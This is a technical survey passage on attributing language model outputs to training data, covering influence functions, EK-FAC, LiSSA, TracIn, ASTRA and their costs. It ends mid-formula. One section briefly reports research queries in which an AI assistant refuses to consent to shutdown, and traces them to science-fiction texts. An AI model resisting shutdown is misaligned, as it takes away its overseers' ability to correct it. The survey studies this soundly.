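# Attributing language model outputs to training data: the cost of influence estimation and whether sparse architectures reduce it

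## What attribution to training data means, and where the cost comes from

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour on a given input. A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model makes a false claim, gives a harmful answer or produces a passage that looks copied, the aim is to find the training texts that made that output likely. People want this to debug models, choose better data, settle copyright questions and audit safety. In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians worked out how far a single observation can move a fitted model, mainly by using influence functions. Koh and Liang (2017) applied influence functions to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

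Influence functions take a lot of computation because they need a gradient for every training example and the inverse of a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters. Much of the work since 2017 tries to reduce this computation, usually through approximations that researchers apply to an ordinary model after training. Newer work instead changes the model so that each output comes from a few parts that developers can connect to data, in the hope that this sparsity makes attribution less demanding. To judge either approach, it helps to know what quantity the methods estimate and which steps take the most computation.

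### The query and the leave-one-out effect

Attribution starts from a query, which is the output whose sources someone wants, expressed as a single number. For a generated answer, *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) uses the average log-probability that the model gives to the answer's tokens after the prompt, which is the negative of the loss on the answer. Most work attributes outputs to single training examples, which for a language model are usually sequences of some fixed length, but *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also lists methods that work with single tokens, groups of examples or whole data sources.

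A natural definition of one example's contribution is then the change in the query when the model is retrained from scratch without that example. This is the leave-one-out effect. It does not measure how closely the example resembles the output. A document can state exactly the fact that the model repeated and still have a leave-one-out effect near zero if fifty other documents also state it.

Nobody can measure this for every example in a large corpus, because each example needs its own training run. A corpus of 160 billion tokens, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens, contains about 156 million sequences, so a model with 8 billion parameters would have to be trained about 156 million times. The results would still be noisy. Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models, and the effect of one sequence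 is probably far smaller than that difference. A clean measurement would have to average over many runs with the example and many without it.

### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang avoid the retraining by asking what happens if the example's weight changes only slightly. Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss, $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, and since the gradient vanishes at a minimum,

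$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

For small $\epsilon$ the new parameters lie close to the old ones, so a first-order expansion around $\hat\theta$ will do. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ drops out because $\hat\theta$ was already a minimum. What remains is

$$H(\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

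Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Removing $z$ altogether means taking away its weight of $1/n$, so $\epsilon=-1/n$. The chain rule then carries the parameter change over to the query $f$:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is the influence function. On the right stands the per-example gradient, the direction in which $z$ pushes the parameters. On the left stands the query gradient, the direction to which the output is sensitive. (Many papers drop the factor $1/n$ or flip the sign. Neither matters for a ranking, as long as one remembers which end is up.)

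The inverse Hessian sits between the two gradients. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the resistance of the other training points. Along directions in which the loss curves steeply, those points hold the parameters in place and removing one example barely moves them, but the same push moves them much further along flat directions. When Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian for a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of the same digit as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

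A calculation by hand shows both how the formula works and where it falls short. Let the training set be the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and let the model be a single parameter $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$ on each number. Least squares gives the mean, $\hat\theta=3$. Take $\theta$ itself as the query, so the query gradient is 1. The second derivative of the average loss is also 1, and the gradient for the 6 is $3-6=-3$. The influence estimate for removing the 6 is therefore

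$$\tfrac13\cdot 1\cdot 1\cdot(-3)=-1,$$

which predicts a new mean of 2. But the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −1.5.

The influence estimate is too small because the formula uses the Hessian from before the 6 was removed. Removing the 6 reduces the curvature by a third, from 1 to 2/3, so the same gradient term now moves the parameter by $-1/(2/3)=-1.5$. Statisticians call this recalculation a one-step Newton update, and it is exact here because the loss is quadratic. Dividing the influence estimate by $1-h$ gives the same result, where $h$ is the example's leverage, meaning its share of the curvature (here 1/3).

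For a mean of $n$ numbers, the estimate is $(n-1)/n$ times the true change. This error is negligible when removing one example among millions, but it matters when removing a large share of the data at once. For neural networks, the more serious doubts are about the derivation, which assumes a strictly convex loss and parameters exactly at its minimum, neither of which holds for real networks.

### Repairing the Hessian

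If training stops before reaching a minimum, the network's Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of the matrix's principal axes. Inverting the matrix replaces each eigenvalue with its reciprocal, so 0.001 becomes 1,000 and −0.001 becomes −1,000. A tiny error in an eigenvalue near zero can therefore reverse the sign of an influence score and make it much larger.

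Researchers usually make two repairs. The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and treats those outputs as if they were linear in the parameters:

$$H_{\mathrm{GN}}=\frac1N\sum J^\top S J,\qquad S=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top.$$

The sum runs over the $N$ predictions in the training data. $J$ holds the derivatives of the raw score for each possible next token, and $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. $S$ never has a negative eigenvalue, so neither does $H_{\mathrm{GN}}$. It can still have eigenvalues at or near zero, so damping adds a constant $\lambda$ to all of them. Methods then invert $H_{\mathrm{GN}}+\lambda I$. Multiplying this inverse by one gradient gives the inverse-Hessian-vector product. Most of the approximation literature concentrates on this step.

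As Klochkov and Liu recount, Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the repaired formula approximates further training from the model's trained state, rather than full retraining. In this further training, the model adjusts to a new weight on the example, with a penalty for drifting from its old outputs and parameters. Experiments are needed to tell whether the resulting scores also predict the effects of real retraining.

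### Three separate costs

Koh and Liang state that the direct calculation takes $O(np^2+p^3)$ operations for $n$ examples and $p$ parameters, with $np^2$ to form the Hessian and $p^3$ to invert it. With 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, which would fill 128 exabytes (128 billion gigabytes) at two bytes each.

The inversion is worse, at about $5\times10^{29}$ operations ($p^3$, leaving constants aside). By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one run of the 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens takes about $7.7\times10^{21}$, and 156 million such runs take about $1.2\times10^{30}$. On this rough count, inverting the Hessian takes nearly half as many operations as retraining the model once for every sequence. Without an approximation to the inverse, the influence function therefore saves little computation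 at this scale.

Influence estimation also requires a gradient for each training example. Each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, so computing them for the whole corpus takes about as much computation as training on it once. Training doesn't save these gradients. The optimiser averages them over a batch and discards them, and they were computed with earlier versions of the parameters anyway.

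Once computed, the gradients can be stored or discarded. In 16-bit precision, one gradient of the 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB, so 156 million of them take about 2.5 exabytes. A drive that reads 10 GB per second would need about eight years to read them for one query. Discarding them means recomputing them whenever a new query arrives. Queries that arrive together can share this computation, which helps a researcher with a fixed list of questions but does little for a service that has to answer them as they come.

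A method can remove one of these computational burdens and leave the others unchanged. EK-FAC, for instance, makes the inversion feasible by writing each layer's curvature as a product of two small matrices with corrected eigenvalues, but it still requires the gradient sweep. Deng and colleagues argue that a faster inverse is no longer enough for large language models, because the products with per-example gradients are now a bottleneck too. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift in methods that compress the gradients and save them to disk, where loading them takes up most of the query time.

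### Why an approximate inverse can go badly wrong

Any practical method replaces $H$ with some approximation $\tilde H$. How much damage this does depends on the condition number, written $\kappa(H)$, which for a positive definite matrix is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, use a standard result from numerical analysis:

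$$\frac{\|H^{-1}g-\tilde H^{-1}g\|}{\|H^{-1}g\|}\;\lesssim\;\kappa(H)\,\frac{\|\tilde H-H\|}{\|H\|}.$$

The relative error in the result can be as large as the relative error in the matrix times the condition number. Suppose a matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, so $\kappa=1{,}000$, and an approximation puts the smaller one at 0.0015. That is an error of 0.05% relative to the largest eigenvalue. But for a gradient along the flat axis, the inverse gives 667 instead of 1,000, an error of a third. The bound allows up to a half. A gradient along the steep axis would have no error, so the condition number describes the worst case rather than the typical one.

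For real language models, the worst case is very bad. Klochkov and Liu estimated the largest and average eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton Hessian for three open models from 2022 and 2023. The smallest eigenvalue can't exceed the average, so dividing the largest by the average gives a lower limit on the condition number. Their illustrative damping value of 5 gives an upper limit. Both limits in the table come from simple arithmetic on their estimates.

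| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Average eigenvalue | Condition number, at least | With damping of 5, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 780 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 84 million | 157 |
| Llama 1, 7 billion | 1,600 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 281 million | 321 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 5,600 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 68 million | 1,121 |

With a condition number of 281 million, even an approximation accurate to one part in a million has no useful guarantee. Ley and colleagues conclude that the problem stems from the model's geometry, not the choice of approximation, and this is a large part of their case for changing the architecture.

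The last column complicates that argument, since damping lowers the condition number to a few hundred without changing the model. But it does so by discarding most of the curvature. The eigenvalues of Llama 1 add up to about 40,000, so at most about 8,000 of its 7 billion directions can have a curvature above 5, the size of the damping term. In all the others, the damping is at least as large as the curvature, and the inverse does little more than divide the gradient by a number between 5 and 10. The few thousand high-curvature directions may still affect the scores a great deal, but over most of the parameter space a heavily damped influence function is close to a plain product of two gradients.

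### Early solvers, and TracIn

Koh and Liang avoided forming the Hessian $H$. Multiplying the Hessian of a single example's loss by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient, so they found $H^{-1}g$ by solving $Hu=g$ with repeated multiplications of this kind. They did this once for each query, then took the dot product of the result with every training gradient.

One solver they used was conjugate gradients, a standard method that passes over the full training set at every iteration. It needs $p$ iterations for an exact answer, although far fewer often give a good one. The other was LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), which samples a little data at each step. In the form that Klochkov and Liu analyse, its update is

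$$u_t=u_{t-1}-\eta\left[(\tilde H_t+\lambda I)\,u_{t-1}-g\right].$$

The bracket measures how far the current guess is from solving the equation, $\tilde H_t$ is the Hessian of a random batch, and $\eta$ is a step size. This update is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic problem, as *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves in a few lines.

The method worked on small problems. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 handwritten digits, ran LiSSA for 5,000 steps, averaged ten repeats, and got estimates close to the results of actual leave-one-out retraining. They also used conjugate gradients on a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters, where the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

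LiSSA acquired a poor reputation on larger networks. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) still describes it as computationally demanding, because each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient and accurate results often take thousands of steps. Klochkov and Liu blame much of the trouble on badly chosen settings. The step size has to suit the largest eigenvalue, and the batch has to be big enough or the method may not converge. With both set properly, the number of steps needed grows with the damped condition number. They recommend at least 500 steps for OPT, 1,000 for Llama 1 and 2,000 for Mistral, and their code runs on 7-billion-parameter models with four A100 GPUs.

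With heavy damping, the inverse takes far less compute than the gradient sweep for a single query. A thousand steps, each on one 1,024-token sequence, cover about a million tokens, while the sweep covers 160 billion. Each step takes three forward passes and one backward pass, but even with batches a hundred times larger, solving for one query would take roughly a thousandth of the sweep's compute. However, damping a thousand times weaker takes about a thousand times as many steps, and each new query must start over because LiSSA leaves almost no intermediate results to reuse.

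TracIn drops the Hessian altogether. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a different definition of influence: add up how much the loss on the query fell at each training step that used the example. If every step uses one example, these contributions sum exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training. A step on example $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, so to first order the loss on a query $z'$ falls by $\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$. Replaying every step would be impractical, and so the working version uses $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$:

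$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_i).$$

In a small digit classifier, the first-order estimate of how a training step would change the loss had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. Pruthi and colleagues also corrupted a tenth of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and ranked each training image by its influence on its own loss. The first 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the corrupted images, while the same share of the influence-function ranking contained less than half. However, they applied both methods only to the network's last layer, and finding bad labels is a different task from predicting the result of retraining.

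The two definitions also give different results for duplicates. If a corpus holds two copies of a document, removing either one changes little, so the leave-one-out effect of each is near zero, while TracIn assigns influence to both. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the leave-one-out definition. That seems right if the goal is to find where a model learned something, but wrong when deciding whether to delete one file.

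TracIn avoids inverting the Hessian but multiplies the gradient computation by the number of checkpoints, so many practitioners use only the last checkpoint. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) calls this variant GradDot. It is the influence formula with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix, and it is known to give too much credit to outlying examples with very large gradients. It still requires the same sweep over the corpus and the same storage.

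### Checking the scores: the linear datamodeling score

With so many approximations in play, researchers need some way to tell whether the scores still mean anything. Leave-one-out effects are too expensive and too noisy to serve as the standard, so Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed testing many examples at once. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, all of the same size, and train a model on each. For every subset, record the actual query value $f(S_j)$, and predict it by adding up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists, averaged over queries:

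$$\mathrm{LDS}=\mathrm{corr}_{\mathrm{rank}}\Big(\{f(S_j)\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big).$$

A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

A high LDS shows that influence estimates rank subsets well, but not that they accurately predict how large the effect of removing data would be. The mean of 1, 2 and 6 is a simple example. If each score estimates how much a number's presence changes the mean, the scores are −2/3, −1/3 and 1. Adding them gives predicted changes of −1, 1/3 and 2/3 for the three subsets of size two, whose actual means are 1.5, 3.5 and 4. The predicted order is correct, so the LDS is 1, but each predicted change from the full mean of 3 is a third too small.

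The test also takes a lot of compute. Park and colleagues suggest retraining 100 to 500 models. The benchmark in *dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution methods, uses only 50, each trained on half the data, but this still adds up to 25 full training runs. Researchers commonly also train several models on each subset to average out the randomness. Very few groups could do this with a model of several billion parameters, so LDS figures come mostly from small models.

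Noise from retraining also pulls the measured correlation towards zero, as Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. If $\nu$ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance and each subset gets $R$ training runs, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\nu/R}$, and the rank correlation shrinks in a similar way when the data are roughly Gaussian. They put $\nu$ at 3.43 for a small image classifier and at 0.39 for GPT-2 on the WikiText-2 corpus. With five runs per subset, even a perfect method would then reach only about 0.77 on the image classifier and about 0.96 on GPT-2. Comparing LDS values across papers with different models or numbers of runs is therefore risky. Vary and colleagues also show how to estimate the noise and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-run score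 with two to five times fewer retrainings.

Adding up individual scores can also fail when training examples work together. Suppose two documents state one premise, two others state a second premise, and the model can answer a question only after training on both premises. Of the six possible pairs of documents, four contain both premises and two don't. By symmetry, all four documents deserve the same score, so every pair has the same sum, and the prediction is the same for pairs that work and pairs that fail. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a case with the same split, four subsets that succeed and two that fail, in which a model of the subsets themselves ranks them perfectly. In such cases, a low LDS can reflect the limits of adding scores, even if each score correctly describes its own example.

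## Approximating the Hessian with Kronecker factors: EK-FAC at 52 billion parameters

Until 2023, the largest networks anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion. They replaced the Hessian with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). Martens and Grosse introduced the basic version, K-FAC, in 2015 to speed up training, and George and colleagues added the eigenvalue correction in 2018. An optimiser has to keep refitting the approximation because the curvature changes during training, but attribution uses a finished model, so one fit serves every query.

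### Two small matrices in place of a huge one

EK-FAC starts from the Gauss-Newton Hessian and zeroes every entry that links two different layers. That leaves one block per weight matrix, and each block can be inverted separately. The blocks are still far too big. A weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs holds 67 million weights, so its block has about $4.5\times10^{15}$ entries, or 9 petabytes at two bytes each.

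K-FAC shrinks the block by exploiting the form of a layer's gradient. For one token, let $a$ be the vector of inputs to the layer and $d$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient for the weight between input $j$ and output $i$ is simply $a_jd_i$. The curvature block is an average of products of such gradients, and K-FAC replaces the average of the products with a product of two averages:

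$$G_\ell=\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes dd^\top\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[dd^\top\big]=A\otimes B.$$

Here $\mathbb E$ is the average over training tokens, and the Kronecker product $A\otimes B$ multiplies each entry of $A$ by the whole of $B$. $A$ holds the covariances of the layer's inputs and $B$ those of its output gradients, both computed without subtracting the mean. For the example matrix, $A$ has about 17 million entries and $B$ about 268 million. Together they have about $2.9\times10^8$ entries, some 16 million times fewer than the full block, and fit in less than 600 megabytes. The inverse of $A\otimes B$ is $A^{-1}\otimes B^{-1}$, so there is no need to form the large matrix.

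(One detail is easy to get wrong. To estimate $B$, the model reads real training text, but the target tokens have to come from its own predictions. Gradients on those sampled targets average out to the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The actual next tokens give a different matrix with worse properties.)

K-FAC can misestimate the curvature even for a single weight, because it multiplies the average squared input by the average squared output gradient instead of averaging their product. Suppose the input is 1 and the output gradient is 3 on half the tokens, and the input is 3 and the output gradient is 1 on the other half. The weight's gradient, the product of the two, is then always 3, so the true curvature is 9. But the squared inputs and the squared output gradients each average 5, so K-FAC estimates 25.

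The eigenvalue correction repairs this kind of error. First, both factors are small enough to diagonalise, which gives $A=Q_A\Lambda_AQ_A^\top$ and $B=Q_B\Lambda_BQ_B^\top$. The eigenvectors of $A\otimes B$ are then the columns of $Q_A\otimes Q_B$, and its eigenvalues are products of one eigenvalue from each factor. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but throws the products away. In their place it uses the measured average of the squared gradient along each eigenvector:

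$$\Lambda_{ii}=\mathbb E\Big[\big((Q_A\otimes Q_B)^\top g\big)_i^2\Big],$$

where $g$ is the sampled gradient of the whole weight matrix, written out as one long vector. For the single weight above, this gives the correct 9. A layer has only as many eigenvalues as weights, so storing them individually is affordable.

Transformers add a further complication because they apply the same weights to every token, so the gradient for a sequence is a sum over its tokens. If the tokens' gradients were independent, the average square of that sum would grow in proportion to the number of tokens, but if they were identical, it would grow with the square of that number. For the 512-token sequences in the study, the two cases differ by a factor of 512. Grosse and colleagues fitted $A$ and $B$ as if the tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues with full-sequence gradients. The scale along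 each axis is therefore right on average, though the axes may be inaccurate.

Grosse and colleagues set the damping constant $\lambda$, layer by layer, to a tenth of the average eigenvalue, which is very light: the damping of 5 in Klochkov and Liu's illustration was almost 900,000 times the average eigenvalue of Llama 1. Lighter damping slows LiSSA down, but with EK-FAC it only changes the numbers in a division, since the inverse-Hessian-vector product for a layer is now

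$$(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}v\;\approx\;(Q_A\otimes Q_B)\,(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}\,(Q_A\otimes Q_B)^\top v.$$

EK-FAC rotates the query gradient into the eigenvector basis, divides each component by its damped eigenvalue, and rotates the result back. For the example matrix, the rotations take about as much computation as running the layer forward and backward on 14,000 tokens, or 27 training sequences, which is far less than a LiSSA run takes.

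The main drawback of EK-FAC is memory use. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues for the example matrix take 5.25 times as much space as its weights, and even for a square matrix they take 3 times as much. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues saved space by splitting the approximation into smaller blocks within each layer, which discards still more of the curvature.

### The couplings that EK-FAC leaves out

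Layer independence is a strong assumption, because layers can compensate for each other. For example, if a unit passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, raising all its incoming weights by 1% and lowering all its outgoing weights by 1% leaves the network's output practically the same. The true curvature along this combined change is therefore zero. In the full Hessian, the entries that link the two layers cancel the layers' separate curvatures. Without those entries, the separate curvatures add up, and the change appears to have positive curvature.

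Within a layer, EK-FAC also loses most of the dependence between inputs and output gradients. The correction accounts for how this dependence affects the size of the curvature along the chosen axes, but not for how it affects the directions those axes should have.

Grosse and colleagues restricted the computation further, to the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, because MLPs hold most of the parameters and earlier work had located factual knowledge there. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao and colleagues (2025) later tested the effect of leaving out attention, using a very small transformer with about 1.2 million MLP parameters and 0.4 million attention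 parameters. EK-FAC's accuracy score was 0.612 with both kinds of parameter and 0.523 with the MLPs alone. Fitting took roughly 1.2 hours either way. Bao and colleagues still consider the MLP-only version a good compromise for large models, where the savings matter more. We can't infer from a model this small how much the 52-billion-parameter study missed by leaving out attention.

EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, so the influence of a training sequence is the sum of one contribution per layer. Researchers can therefore see which parts of the network the influence comes from.

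### The training gradients become the main cost

EK-FAC did not reduce the cost of the gradient sweep, which Grosse and colleagues estimated at millions of dollars for a whole corpus. Saving the gradients for later queries would not have helped, because loading them from disk took longer than recomputing them.

One of their two remedies was to filter the corpus before computing any gradients. They ranked documents with TF-IDF, a search technique that counts the words a document shares with the query and gives more weight to rare ones, and kept the top 10,000 sequences. This greatly reduced the computation but biased the results. The filter removes texts that express the same idea as the query in different words, and those were the kind of influential texts they hoped to find. If two queries have different influential texts, the filter may also be the reason.

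The other remedy was to process many queries in a single sweep, which works only if all the queries' vectors fit in memory. After multiplication by the inverse Hessian, each query's vector consists of one matrix per layer, the same size as that layer's weights. Grosse and colleagues compressed each matrix to rank 32 by storing it as a product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 16,384 layer, this takes about 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million. The compression hardly changed the scores, even on the 52-billion-parameter model, and let them hold hundreds of queries in memory at once.

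Grosse and colleagues still searched only part of the corpus. To decide how much to search, they fitted a power law to the highest scores and estimated how many random sequences they would have to scan to find ten as influential as the filter's top ten. The estimate was about 5 million sequences for most queries, and they scanned at least 10 million, or roughly 5 billion tokens. But the filter misses abstract matches, so equalling its top ten is a rather weak standard. They accept that they probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they show.

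### Comparing the scores with slower methods

Retraining was not feasible, so Grosse and colleagues used the penalised further training that the damped formula approximates as their reference. They could do this training accurately on small regression and image tasks. For a language model with 810 million parameters, which they tested on five queries, they could only approximate the reference with a long run of ordinary optimisation.

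EK-FAC's correlation with the reference was about as high as LiSSA's on every task, and both correlated better with it than the plain product of two gradients. For several queries, EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, even counting the time for fitting. On the language model, the top sequences from EK-FAC clearly shared words with the query, while those from the plain gradient product, which ignores curvature, had no noticeable connection to it.

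These checks support EK-FAC only as a substitute for LiSSA. The largest model they cover is 65 times smaller than the one used for most of the study's examples. They also don't test whether the scores predict what happens when a model trains from scratch on different data.

*Usable XAI* (2024) describes an independent implementation of EK-FAC for open models of up to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral.

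### What the influential sequences looked like

The study covered four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Its most consistent finding was that influential sequences became more abstract as the models grew. They mostly shared words with the query for the smallest model, but more often shared the query's subject for the largest. The table shows four of the published examples.

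| Query | Influential text, 810 million parameters | Influential text, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down | A political report containing the words "continue existing" | A science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal is sorry that its crew can't stay |
| An assistant rejects a bargain between helpfulness and harmlessness | A comment on parody that mentions "a race to the bottom" | A discussion of how to design an AI agent's objectives |
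| A word problem about selling clips | A legal text about clips on an elevator cable | A worked calculation of the average number of friends |
| A binary search program with meaningless variable names | A sequence repeating the letters A, B and C | A binary search written in Java |

Grosse and colleagues picked these examples by hand. The calculation about friends ranked second for its query, and the Java program third. They had also excluded sequences in which nearly all the influence came from a few tokens, because these usually looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such sequences are errors of the method or real influences, so this filter may be part of why the rankings look sensible.

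A test with translated queries depended less on the choice of examples. It measured the influence of the ten most influential English sequences for two English queries, then measured the influence of the same sequences after the queries were translated into Korean and Turkish. Their influence fell to almost nothing in the smallest model, but more of it remained as model size increased.

In the 22-billion-parameter model, influence was concentrated, but not in one or two documents. The top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence score of 1 means that one more copy of the sequence would make the completion about 2.7 times as likely. Scores above 0.1, which correspond to an increase in likelihood of about 10%, were rare, and no sequence reached 1 for the eight queries plotted.

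Apart from famous quotations, Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of the assistant copying a sentence from its training data. To check that the method could detect copying, they ran six famous passages as queries, and the top sequences always contained the exact text. The scores varied widely, though. The best match for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, while the best match for the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, a book review that quoted it word for word, scored only 0.009. The model had probably seen the line so often that one more copy would add very little. A low score therefore doesn't show that a text is unrelated to the output, which makes influence scores awkward evidence in a copyright dispute.

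Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was surprisingly sensitive to word order. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", influential texts mentioned the office first and then George Washington. When they wrote artificial training sequences with the key phrases in the opposite order, the influence fell to nearly zero. A model that had learned the fact as a symmetrical relation should have benefited from both orders.

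Averaged over many queries, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers. It was more concentrated in the upper layers for simple facts and memorised quotations, and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation. When Grosse and colleagues counted only the middle layers, the most influential sequences were more abstract. Many earlier studies used only the last layer to save computation, and on this evidence they would have missed much of the more abstract influence.

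For role-playing responses, such as refusing to be shut down, the influential texts were mostly examples or descriptions of similar behaviour. Grosse and colleagues interpret this as imitation rather than planning. However, the dialogues came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the influence scores came from smaller pretrained models that had not gone through that fine-tuning. The scores can therefore show why the assistant could produce a response, but not why it produced that one rather than another.

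### ASTRA: correcting EK-FAC's answer step by step

EK-FAC has a fixed error that no amount of extra computation reduces. LiSSA has the opposite problem, since it approaches the right answer but often very slowly. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combined them in a method called ASTRA. It uses LiSSA's update but multiplies each correction by the EK-FAC inverse:

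$$u_t=u_{t-1}-\eta\,(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}\Big[(\tilde G_t+\lambda I)\,u_{t-1}-g\Big].$$

$\hat G$ is the EK-FAC approximation and $\tilde G_t$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian of a random batch. If the iteration starts from zero with a step size of 1, the first step gives exactly EK-FAC's answer. Later steps remove its error because the bracket contains the true curvature rather than the approximation.

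In the earlier example, the matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, and the approximation puts the smaller one at 0.0015. Along the flat axis, the approximate inverse therefore gives 667 instead of the correct 1,000. Without damping or sampling noise, three more steps of ASTRA bring this to 889, 963 and then 988. LiSSA with the same step size needs about 4,400 steps to get that close.

On real networks, Wang and colleagues ran ASTRA for 200 steps on most tasks and 300 on GPT-2. They measured the gain with the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on seven small training set-ups. In many of them, ASTRA's influence scores reached an LDS of about 0.5, and averaging the scores over models trained with different random seeds often raised this to 0.6. ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost every case.

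The largest gain was on a convolutional image network, where the averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. That gain doesn't apply to language models, because EK-FAC needs two extra assumptions for convolutional layers, which left more error for ASTRA to remove. The only language model tested was GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 sequences, and even for that model the reference values required fine-tuning 1,000 models.

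The results also change how to interpret the earlier comparison with LiSSA. Wang and colleagues show that stopping LiSSA after $J$ steps has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\eta J)$ to the damping, which mostly suppresses the flat directions. When they computed influence scores from only the steeper part of the curvature in two small image classifiers, the LDS dropped noticeably. A LiSSA run that ends too early can therefore lose useful information, so EK-FAC's match with LiSSA in 2023 doesn't show that EK-FAC was close to the exact inverse. Heavy damping may lose the same information, as may gradient projection if it discards flat directions.

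The percentage of extra computation ASTRA adds depends on the size of the search. On GPT-2, 300 steps with batches of 16 process 4,800 sequences per query, slightly more than the fine-tuning set contains. In a search of 10 million sequences shared by 100 queries, each query's share is 100,000 gradients, so the same number of steps would add about 5%. Nobody has shown that 300 steps would be enough for a model with billions of parameters. Averaging over several models adds much more computation, because each one requires its own training run, EK-FAC fit and gradient sweep.

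### Tracing a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data

The assistants people use are fine-tuned from pretrained models, so Bao and colleagues extended EK-FAC to attribute a fine-tuned model's output to its pretraining data. A pretraining example affects that output only by changing the pretrained parameters, which change the fine-tuned parameters, so the formula needs two Hessians.

To see where they come from, suppose that fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}\|^2$ for moving away from the pretrained parameters $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$. A small shift in $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ then moves the fine-tuned parameters $\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}$ by $\alpha(H_{\mathrm{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}$ times that shift. Inserting this factor into the ordinary influence function gives, up to a constant,

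$$\nabla f(\theta_{\mathrm{ft}})^\top\;\alpha\,(H_{\mathrm{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\;H_{\mathrm{pre}}^{-1}\;\nabla L(z,\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}).$$

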